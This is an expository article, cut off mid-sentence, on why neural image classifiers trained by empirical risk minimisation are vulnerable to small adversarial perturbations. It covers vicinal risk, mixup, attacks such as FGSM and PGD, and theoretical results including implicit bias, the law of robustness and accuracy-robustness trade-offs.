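# Adversarial vulnerability under standard training, and what vicinal risk methods such as mixup do about it

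## Empirical risk, vicinal risk and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained neural network to give a wrong answer when someone changes its input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers know it best from image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier can label new photographs very well and still misclassify nearly any of them as an ostrich after an attacker slightly adjusts the pixels.

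Adversarial vulnerability has a lot to do with what training optimises. Standard training evaluates the loss only on the training examples. Vicinal training, of which mixup is the best-known kind, evaluates it on a neighbourhood of those examples, while an attacker searches a neighbourhood for the point where the loss is highest. All three use the same loss function, so they are easy to compare when written in the same notation.

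### Expected and empirical risk

Suppose the world supplies pairs $(x, y)$, a picture and its correct label, from some distribution $P$. Let $f$ be the network and $\ell$ a loss function, which is large when the prediction $f(x)$ is far from $y$. The expected risk is the average loss over everything $P$ might supply:

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y).$$

Nobody knows $P$. An engineer has $n$ training examples, and so replaces $P$ with the empirical distribution, which puts a point mass of weight $1/n$ on each example and no probability anywhere else. The integral then collapses into an ordinary average, the empirical risk:

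$$R_\delta(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the $f$ for which this number is lowest. "Standard training" is another name for it here.

The formula involves $f$ only at the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so two networks that agree at those points have the same empirical risk, even if one of them changes its answer very close to every example. Classical learning theory guarantees that ERM converges as long as the size of the model does not grow with the number of examples, but Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) observe in *mixup* that modern practice breaks this condition. They cite a network with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. A network of that size can lower the empirical risk by memorising the training images.

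### Vicinal risk

Vladimir Vapnik briefly introduced an alternative in a 1999 textbook, and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), worked it out with him. They replace each point mass with a small cloud of probability around the example. The cloud around example $i$ is its vicinity, $\nu_i$, and the average of the clouds is a new stand-in for $P$:

$$P_\nu = \frac{\nu_1 + \nu_2 + \dots + \nu_n}{n}, \qquad R_\nu(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \sim P_\nu}\, \ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}).$$

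Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) chooses the $f$ with the lowest $R_\nu$. In practice, a program draws virtual examples $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ from the clouds and averages the loss over them.

The simplest cloud is a Gaussian one: add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture and keep its label. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with squared error, one can do the averaging by hand. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and the vicinal risk is

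$$R_\nu(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i + b - y_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2.$$

This is the empirical risk plus a penalty on large weights, a method statisticians had long used under the name ridge regression. Choosing a vicinity can therefore amount to preferring some functions over others.

Flips and crops fit the same scheme. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes these older augmentations as transformations of a single example that do not change its label. Chapelle and colleagues had already treated shifts and rotations of scanned characters this way, stretching the distribution around each example in the directions along which the label should not change.

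Whether vicinal risk minimization helps depends on the choice of vicinity. Chapelle and colleagues name two factors, the quality of $P_\nu$ as an estimate of $P$ and the size of the class of functions from which training may choose. A poor estimate does little harm if the class is small, and if the estimate is close enough to $P$, the class can even include all possible functions. Large neural networks are close to this unrestricted case, so the choice of vicinity matters a good deal for them. The experiments in the 2000 paper measured ordinary accuracy and did not include adversarial attacks. On a breast-cancer dataset with ten training examples, for instance, error fell from 11.3% for a hard-margin support vector machine to 9.6% for a linear classifier with Gaussian vicinities of adjusted width.

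### Mixup

Gaussian noise, flips and crops all keep the label of the original example, and someone has to know which transformations are safe. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed a vicinity that needs no such knowledge, and offered it as a remedy for memorisation and for sensitivity to adversarial examples. Mixup draws two training examples at random, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and averages both the inputs and the labels:

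$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j.$$

The labels are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. To get the vicinity $\nu_i$ of one example, hold $i$ fixed, let $j$ be any of the $n$ training examples with equal probability, and let $\lambda$ vary. Write $(\tilde{x}_{ij}, \tilde{y}_{ij})$ for the mixture of examples $i$ and $j$. The vicinal risk is then the average loss over all pairs and all weights:

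$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}_\lambda\, \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_{ij}), \tilde{y}_{ij}\big).$$

The vicinity of each example thus consists of the line segments from it to every other training example, with the label interpolated along each segment.

Take pictures of three pixels. Let $x_i = (1.0, 0.2, 0.0)$ be a cat with label $(1, 0)$ and $x_j = (0.0, 0.6, 1.0)$ a dog with label $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 0.7$ the mixed input is

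$$\tilde{x} = 0.7\,(1.0, 0.2, 0.0) + 0.3\,(0.0, 0.6, 1.0) = (0.70, 0.32, 0.30),$$

and the mixed label is $(0.7, 0.3)$. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that assigns probabilities $p_{\text{cat}}$ and $p_{\text{dog}}$ to this input pays $-0.7 \ln p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \ln p_{\text{dog}}$. A confident answer of 0.99 for cat costs 1.39. The cheapest answer is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, at 0.61. So mixup rewards a network for moving gradually from one class to the other along the line between two examples, and it charges for confidence in the middle.

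The weight comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$, which the engineer sets. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Larger values push the weights towards one half, and smaller values push them towards 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$ about two thirds of the weights fall within 0.1 of either end, so most virtual examples are nearly real ones. In the limit as $\alpha$ goes to 0, the weight is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, each virtual example is one of the two originals, and the mixup risk of any given network equals its empirical risk. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, values between 0.1 and 0.4 improved on ERM and large values led to underfitting.

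The best network for a vanishingly small vicinity need not be the one that ERM would have found. Chapelle and colleagues make this point for Gaussian noise and linear classifiers. When $\sigma$ is zero, the method is ERM, and all boundaries that separate the training classes are equally good. When $\sigma$ is small but positive, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the risk. So as $\sigma$ shrinks, the best boundary approaches the one farthest from its nearest examples, which is the boundary of a support vector machine.

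The four methods differ only in what they put around a training example. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (Zhang, Hsieh and Tao, 2018) makes this explicit for noise and mixup with a single general formula.

| Method | Virtual input | Virtual label |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $x_i$ | $y_i$ |
| Gaussian noise | $x_i + z$, with $z$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | $y_i$ |
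| Flips and crops | $x_i$ after a random flip or crop | $y_i$ |
| Mixup | $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j$ | $\lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$ |

The ImageNet networks that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues label "ERM" were trained on random crops and flips, as nearly all image classifiers are. Strictly speaking, their experiment therefore compares training on one vicinity with training on a larger one. Mixup has since spread beyond photographs, and *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists versions for text, speech and graphs.

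### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that most people in the field took for granted: that a network which classifies a picture correctly will also classify its immediate surroundings correctly. For a picture $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce the error:

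$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0, 1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps the $m$ pixel values in their legal range. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for class $l$, and searched over the weight until the network returned $l$.

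They found such a change for every picture they tried. The networks included small classifiers trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs. One of the digit networks had a test error of 1.64%, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error on the training pictures from 0% to 100%. The size of the changes alone did not explain these errors, because Gaussian noise of nearly twice that size, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused none on the same pictures.

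Some of the changes that fooled one network also fooled another trained on different pictures. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in two, trained a network on each half, and tested each network on pictures altered to fool the other. With the smallest effective changes, the second network misclassified 5.9% of the pictures made for the first, compared with 2.4% under random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

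Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of pictures, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so even an invisible change of $\epsilon = 0.007$ to each one shifts the output by about a thousand times the average weight magnitude. On this view, networks built from mostly linear parts have the same problem. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this explanation, reporting that networks are unusually non-linear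 in these adversarial directions.

Whatever its standing as an explanation, the linear view produced a very cheap attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The attack needs little computation, which also made adversarial training practical. This method trains the network on new adversarial examples generated against its current state, and it reduced the error under the same attack to 17.9%.

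Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) reported in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that researchers had found adversarial vulnerability in virtually every application of deep networks.

### Adversarial loss

An attacker who may change an input by at most $\epsilon$ will pick the change that hurts most. Averaging the damage over the training or test examples gives the adversarial loss:

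$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert r \rVert_p \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x_i + r), y_i).$$

Compare the vicinal risk for a cloud that keeps the label:

$$R_\nu(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim \nu_i}\, \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i).$$

Adversarial risk replaces the average loss over the vicinal distribution with the maximum loss within the attacker's radius. If the distribution lies inside that radius, the average cannot exceed the maximum, so a low adversarial loss guarantees a low vicinal risk. The converse is false, because a network can do well almost everywhere in the neighbourhood and still have one bad direction that an attacker can exploit.

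The subscript $p$ in the formula specifies which norm measures the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the three-pixel example above, mixup moved the cat by $(-0.30, 0.12, 0.30)$, which has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.30 and an $L_2$ norm of about 0.44. The two norms can differ widely in high dimensions. A change of 0.25 to every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST digit has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.25 and an $L_2$ norm of 7.

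The example also shows why mixup is harder than noise to relate to adversarial loss. Unless $\lambda$ is very close to 0 or 1, the virtual examples lie far outside the radii that attackers usually use, and only in the directions of other training examples. Any benefit inside the radius has to come indirectly, from how training on those distant points changes the network near the real ones.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point at which the predicted class changes. A correctly classified input is safe from every attack within a given radius if its margin is larger than that radius. The search by Szegedy and colleagues gives an upper bound on the margin, since any perturbation that changes the predicted class must be at least as large as the margin.

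### Attacks and how to read their results

Nobody can compute the maximum in the adversarial loss exactly for a large network, so every practical attack approximates it. FGSM does so with one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the input back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. I-FGSM is a similar iterative attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, made PGD the inner loop of adversarial training, where the network's parameters are trained to minimise the adversarial loss while PGD approximates the maximum. Madry's team found that PGD runs from different random starting points often reached solutions of comparable quality, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the attack comes near the true maximum.

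FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which means they need the gradients of the network under attack. A black-box attacker doesn't have these gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network whose gradients are available, then uses them on the target. This relies on the two networks misclassifying many of the same examples, as networks did in the MNIST experiment. The attacker can also query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its loss.

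The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius. The figure means little unless both the attack and the radius are reported. It is also only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that radius, because the attack used may miss adversarial examples that exist.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers often use to compare defences. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, a third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings stay the same for every defence, so researchers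 aren't tempted to choose ones that look reasonable but make the attack fail.

The gradient-free attack is included because gradients can mislead. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain close by, so the network looks robust but is not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes. A defence may include an operation with no usable derivative, it may add randomness at test time so that each gradient differs from the last, or its gradients may vanish or explode in a very deep computation. A designer can introduce any of these by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a simple check. Attacks that use gradients have more information and should do better than attacks that don't, so a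 network that resists PGD but fails against a gradient-free search is probably masking. The check matters for any method that changes the slope of the loss around the training examples, as mixup does, because a flatter slope may mean that the decision boundary has moved away from those examples, or only that the gradient no longer gives a one-step attack a useful direction.

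## Proofs about why standard training permits small adversarial changes

The proofs in this area divide roughly by whether unlimited training examples would have stopped an attacker from breaking a classifier trained by ERM.

According to the finite-data diagnosis, more training examples would have prevented the vulnerability. ERM minimises the empirical risk $R_\delta$, which is a poor substitute for the expected risk $R$ because it ignores everything between the training points. A network that really minimised $R$ might be safe. According to the objective diagnosis, more examples would not have helped, because the expected risk is also an average and can be very low even when every input has a misclassified point close by. In some problems, the classifier with the lowest expected risk is itself vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

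Vicinal risk minimisation addresses the finite-data diagnosis more directly, by trying to improve the estimate of $P$. If the estimate were perfect, $R_\nu$ would equal $R$, and any fragility in the minimiser of $R$ would remain. A vicinity can also be wider than $P$, or include labels that $P$ would never produce, as mixup's does. The method then changes the objective too, but the general principle does not ensure that the change protects against an attacker.

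### Capacity and memorisation

In the original case for mixup, Zhang and colleagues argue that when very large networks memorise their finite training data, they behave badly outside it, including on adversarial examples. Besides the CIFAR-10 network, they cite a network with $10^8$ parameters for the million images of ImageNet and one with $2 \times 10^{10}$ for a text collection of a billion words.

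*mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* gives good evidence that ERM memorises and that mixup discourages it. In one experiment, half of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones. By the end of training, the ERM network had learned nearly all the corrupted labels, with an error of 0.64% on them. Its error on clean test images was 44.6%. A network trained with strong mixup ($\alpha = 32$) still disagreed with 85.71% of the corrupted labels, and its test error was 12.7%.

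The step from memorisation to adversarial examples is weaker. The classical guarantee for ERM concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between $R(f)$ and $R_\delta(f)$. Both are averages over unaltered inputs, so a small gap does not bound the adversarial loss as long as the points where $f$ fails have low probability under $P$. For example, the digit network of Szegedy and colleagues was accurate on clean test images but wrong on every altered training image.

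Memorisation doesn't imply fragility either. The nearest-neighbour rule memorises the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) describes data on which this rule withstands far larger changes than a network trained by gradient descent. Excess capacity therefore explains why low empirical risk doesn't rule out fragile networks, but not why training produces one.

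### Which network gradient training selects

When many networks fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one results. Researchers call its tendency to produce some networks rather than others implicit bias. Most work on implicit bias tries to explain why large networks generalise. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed that the same bias can lead to a network that is vulnerable to small adversarial changes, even though a robust one exists.

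They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged:

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

The sign of the network's output $f(x)$ gives the class. The training inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions and are nearly orthogonal to each other. Two of them are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so an $L_2$ change of order $\sqrt{d}$ is always enough to flip the class in any network. Vardi and colleagues construct a network whose robustness matches this limit up to a constant factor. It has one hidden unit for each training example, with a negative bias that keeps the unit off for all the other examples.

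To find out where training goes, they use an existing theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly with a low enough loss, its parameters $\theta$ converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

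where the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$. Training thus favours small parameters that still produce an output of at least 1 in the right direction. The literature calls this margin maximisation, but this margin belongs to the space of parameters. For a linear classifier, maximising it also maximises the distance from the examples to the decision boundary. For a ReLU network the two goals can conflict.

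A small case, adapted from theirs, shows how. Let $d = 10{,}000$ and let example $i$ have the value 100 in coordinate $i$ and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples are positive and the rest negative. Write $u_j$ for coordinate $j$ of the input, and compare two networks with one hidden unit per example:

| | Hidden unit $j$ | Sum of squared parameters | Result of small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
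| Robust network | $\max(0,\; 0.02\,u_j - 1)$ | 20,004 | No change shorter than 50 flips an example |
| Fragile network | $\max(0,\; 0.01\,u_j)$ | 10,001 | A change of length 2.8 flips an example |

The robust and fragile networks both output exactly $+1$ on the positive examples and $-1$ on the negative ones. In the robust network, a unit stays off until its coordinate passes 50. In the fragile network, all the units that should ignore an example are exactly at their threshold. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 negative coordinates of a positive example therefore makes each negative unit in the fragile network contribute $-0.0004$. These contributions add up to $-2$ and move the output from $+1$ to $-1$. The fragile network ranks higher under the criterion that describes gradient flow because its parameters are smaller.

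The theorem establishes a similar result for every point satisfying the optimality conditions. If each class has a fixed share of the $n$ examples, subtracting a single vector from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones flips the network's prediction on every example. This vector is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. When $n$ is proportional to $d$ and the inputs are close enough to orthogonal, its length stays constant while the robust network's tolerance grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Since the vector depends only on the training data, it also transfers to any other one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained to this limit on the same data.

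The theorem covers only changes to training inputs, and for random inputs it allows no more than about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments on larger training sets, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs of up to 1,000 dimensions. A single change much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ still flipped the predicted label of every example whose output was close to the minimum, and those examples made up at least 92% of each training set. Networks with between 100 and 8,000 hidden units gave almost the same result. However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could only memorize the training set.

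Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions by assuming that the inputs fall into $k$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal, and all the inputs in a cluster share a label. The theorem holds for training sets from about $k \ln^2 d$ examples up to a limit that grows faster than any power of $d$. A network trained to the same optimality conditions classifies new examples almost perfectly, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its predictions on nearly all of them. Again, there exists a network that classifies new examples correctly and withstands changes up to $\sqrt{d}/8$.

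The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier that adds up the evidence for all $k$ clusters. Classifying an input from one cluster requires only one of those terms, but an attacker can change all $k$ at once. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network has the same weakness, although it could in principle set the irrelevant terms to zero.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed the course of gradient descent, whereas the earlier proofs described only its limit. In a similar model with exactly orthogonal clusters, small initial weights and a fixed output layer, they prove that each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centres. They also prove that ordinary training avoids this problem if the labels name the cluster and not just the class. The same kind of network then learns the clusters separately, and the resulting two-class classifier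 reaches the best possible order of robustness, $\sqrt{d}$.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reply that the architecture is also partly responsible. They keep two-class labels but change the hidden unit so that it raises the ReLU output to a power and divides by a matching power of the weight's length. This favours inputs that point in nearly the same direction as the weight. They argue that with a power of three or more, units align with individual clusters instead of class averages. With $k$ clusters whose centres have length 1, the classifier based on class averages fails at a perturbation radius of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.32 for ten clusters, while the classifier based on individual clusters fails at about 0.71 for any number of clusters.

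Min and Vidal prove these radii for two classifiers they write down explicitly. They conjecture that training finds these classifiers, and support this with a theorem about the early phase of training and with simulations. Li and colleagues say that their own proof settles the half of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks, in the setting they study. In a test on real digits, the modified network was trained to tell even from odd. It was more robust under a strong iterative attack and slightly more accurate on clean images. However, its units had not learned the individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain.

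None of this quite fits the finite-data diagnosis as I first stated it, because the training set in Frei and colleagues' work can be enormous.

 

The robust network also has almost no expected error, so the objective doesn't rule it out. Inputs between the clusters have almost no probability under $P$, so more samples from $P$ will not land there. The bias toward small parameters determines the network's behavior in that region. A vicinity that puts virtual examples between the clusters would at least constrain the network there. Mixup's line segments run through that region, but these theorems do not cover training on them.

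### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a network may need to be very large before it can fit its data smoothly. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat the size of modern networks as part of the problem.

The Lipschitz constant, $\text{Lip}(f)$, measures smoothness. It is the most the output can change per unit of $L_2$ change in the input, anywhere in the input space. The theorem makes three assumptions.

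- The functions under consideration depend smoothly on $N$ real parameters of moderate size.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.
- The labels contain some noise, with average variance $\sigma^2 > 0$ given the input.

If the training error then falls below the noise level by some amount $\gamma$, with high probability

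$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Keeping the Lipschitz constant moderate therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as fitting the data at all.

The proof relies mainly on a counting argument. It starts with one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and assigns the inputs random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Isoperimetry implies that $f$ takes at least one of these values on a share of inputs no larger than about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that $f$ fits all $n$ labels is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. The chance that a family of $M$ functions contains a fit is at most $M$ times as large, so a fit is very unlikely unless $\ln M$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A family with $N$ parameters behaves roughly like a finite one with $\ln M$ proportional to $N$, which gives the formula.

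CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so

$$nd = 50{,}000 \times 3{,}072 \approx 1.5 \times 10^8.$$

For the million-parameter network that Zhang and colleagues mention, $\sqrt{nd/N}$ is about 12. This number is only a rough guide, because natural images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 30, $nd$ would be 1.5 million and $\sqrt{nd/N}$ would be close to 1. Bubeck and Sellke make similar estimates for MNIST and ImageNet and call them highly speculative. For MNIST, with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimate $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters, while robustly trained networks in Madry's experiments started to do well between $2 \times 10^5$ and $3 \times 10^6$. For ImageNet they estimate $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$, well above the $10^8$ to $10^9$ of the robustly trained networks of the time.

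This result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, drops the assumption. According to Peter's *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), the bound then falls to order $\sqrt{n/N}$, without the factor $d$, for inputs in any bounded region. Peter keeps the original rate under weaker assumptions than Bubeck and Sellke made. His versions cover inputs with heavier tails, mixtures whose components differ in how concentrated they are, networks with several outputs, and training examples that depend on one another in sequence. He also reports that Shmalo, in a preprint of July 2026, proved the law for two-layer networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor.

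I think the law is often read too strongly. 

It gives a necessary condition for smoothness, not a sufficient one, so a large network may still not be smooth. The fragile networks of Frei and colleagues can have any number of hidden units. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay fragile at every size. In the same work, some networks in the neural tangent kernel regime (an approximation that treats very wide networks as nearly linear in their parameters) do become robust at around $nd$ parameters. Even in this regime, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes the robustness of networks under standard training as largely unexplored.

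A large Lipschitz constant is also limited evidence of fragility, because the function may be steep only far from any real input. Peter summarises a classification result by von Berg and colleagues (2026) that bounds the margin directly. For a classifier that fits $n$ examples and comes from a finite family of $M$ classifiers, with $\ln M \ge n$, the expected distance to the decision boundary is at most of order $\ln M / (n\sqrt{d})$. Here too, a larger family allows larger margins.

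The law applies only to a function that fits its training data with error below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a possible way to avoid it. Strong mixup may be another. In the experiment with corrupted labels, the network trained with strong mixup did not learn most of the false labels, so the law may not have applied to it. In that case, a smoother fit would be possible with a smaller network, but not guaranteed.

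### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Schmidt and colleagues, gives the clearest support for the finite-data diagnosis. They draw a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then draw an input from a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The learner has to estimate the vector $\theta^*$. They choose $\sigma$ so that a single training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, and show that robust accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks requires many more examples.

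Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ features, every entry of $\theta^*$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 5$. A learner with one example $(x_1, y_1)$ can use $w = y_1 x_1$ as its weight vector and classify by the sign of $w \cdot x$. On a new input, the score in favour of the correct class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

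An attacker who may change each feature by $\epsilon$ can lower that score by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise from the single example, and the sum is about 40,700. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack lowers the score by about 20,300, twice its average, and robust accuracy is practically zero. With 100 examples, the learner can average the vectors $y_i x_i$, which reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5. The sum of the absolute weights falls to about 10,100, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the classifier is still correct almost every time.

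The 100 in this example is $\sqrt{d}$, and the requirement scales this way in general. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) state that robust learning needs at least order $\sqrt{d}$ examples, whereas ordinary learning needs one. This is because noise in the weights partly cancels when the classifier adds up an ordinary input, but an attacker can match the sign of every noisy weight so that all the noise adds up.

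Schmidt and colleagues prove their lower bound for every learning algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor, so it also applies to vicinal methods. Drawing virtual examples around or between the real ones adds no information about $\theta^*$. A vicinity can make up for missing data only if it brings in outside knowledge, such as the fact that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Mixup was appealing because it needs no such knowledge, but in this model that is a disadvantage.

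### When the best average classifier is fragile

In the Gaussian example, each feature had a mean of 1 and the attacker could shift it by 0.5, so every feature stayed correlated with the label. More data solved the problem. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras and colleagues, considers an attacker who can shift features by more than their means.

Their model has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ with probability $q$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features is weak, a Gaussian with a small mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, any single one predicts the label little better than chance. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, because noise would have to push it more than three standard deviations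 in the wrong direction to flip it.

If the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, their average has mean $-0.03y$, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift is much smaller than each feature's standard deviation of 1.

More data cannot help here, because the example assumes that the learner knows the distribution exactly. Suppose $q = 0.95$. The classifier with the lowest possible expected error combines the strong feature with the weak ones and gives most of the weight to the weak ones. It is about 99.95% accurate on clean inputs and about 0.6% accurate after the shift. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases, as long as the attacker's radius is below 1. Minimizing expected error therefore selects the fragile classifier.

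Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. If a classifier is wrong on a share $\beta$ of clean inputs, its accuracy against shifts of $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\beta.$$

After the shift, the weak features of a positive input have the same distribution as those of a clean negative input. Only the strong feature still distinguishes the two, and its value is at most $q/(1-q)$ times as likely under one label as under the other. A classifier that is nearly always right on clean negative inputs must therefore classify most shifted positive inputs as negative. For $q = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

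Training on random noise around each input does little about this. Even if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, nearly 17 times the attacker's shift, the average of the weak features still predicts the label correctly about 98% of the time, so using it still lowers a vicinal risk that keeps the labels. To help, the vicinity would have to make the weak features unreliable in the way the attacker does.

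The conclusion depends on the radius, since the averaging classifier would still be right 84% of the time at 0.02 per feature. It also assumes that a classifier should not need the weak features, even though the shifted input does resemble the other class in those coordinates. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) generalises the point to losses that are linear in the features, where the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the non-robust features. Removing them ends the trade-off but leaves the problem of finding robust features that are just as informative.

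Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on real images. They trained standard models on the features most correlated with the label, then added weaker ones. Past a certain point, adding features raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robustness. They note that with finite data some of these weak correlations could be accidents of the sample, in which case the two diagnoses overlap.

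### Concentration of measure

Some distributions allow no robust classifier at all. Min and Vidal cite proofs of this kind by Fawzi, Dohmatob, Shafahi and others from 2018 and 2019. A simple version follows from isoperimetry, the same property that the law of robustness uses. In the form that Bubeck and Sellke give, every function $g$ with Lipschitz constant 1 satisfies

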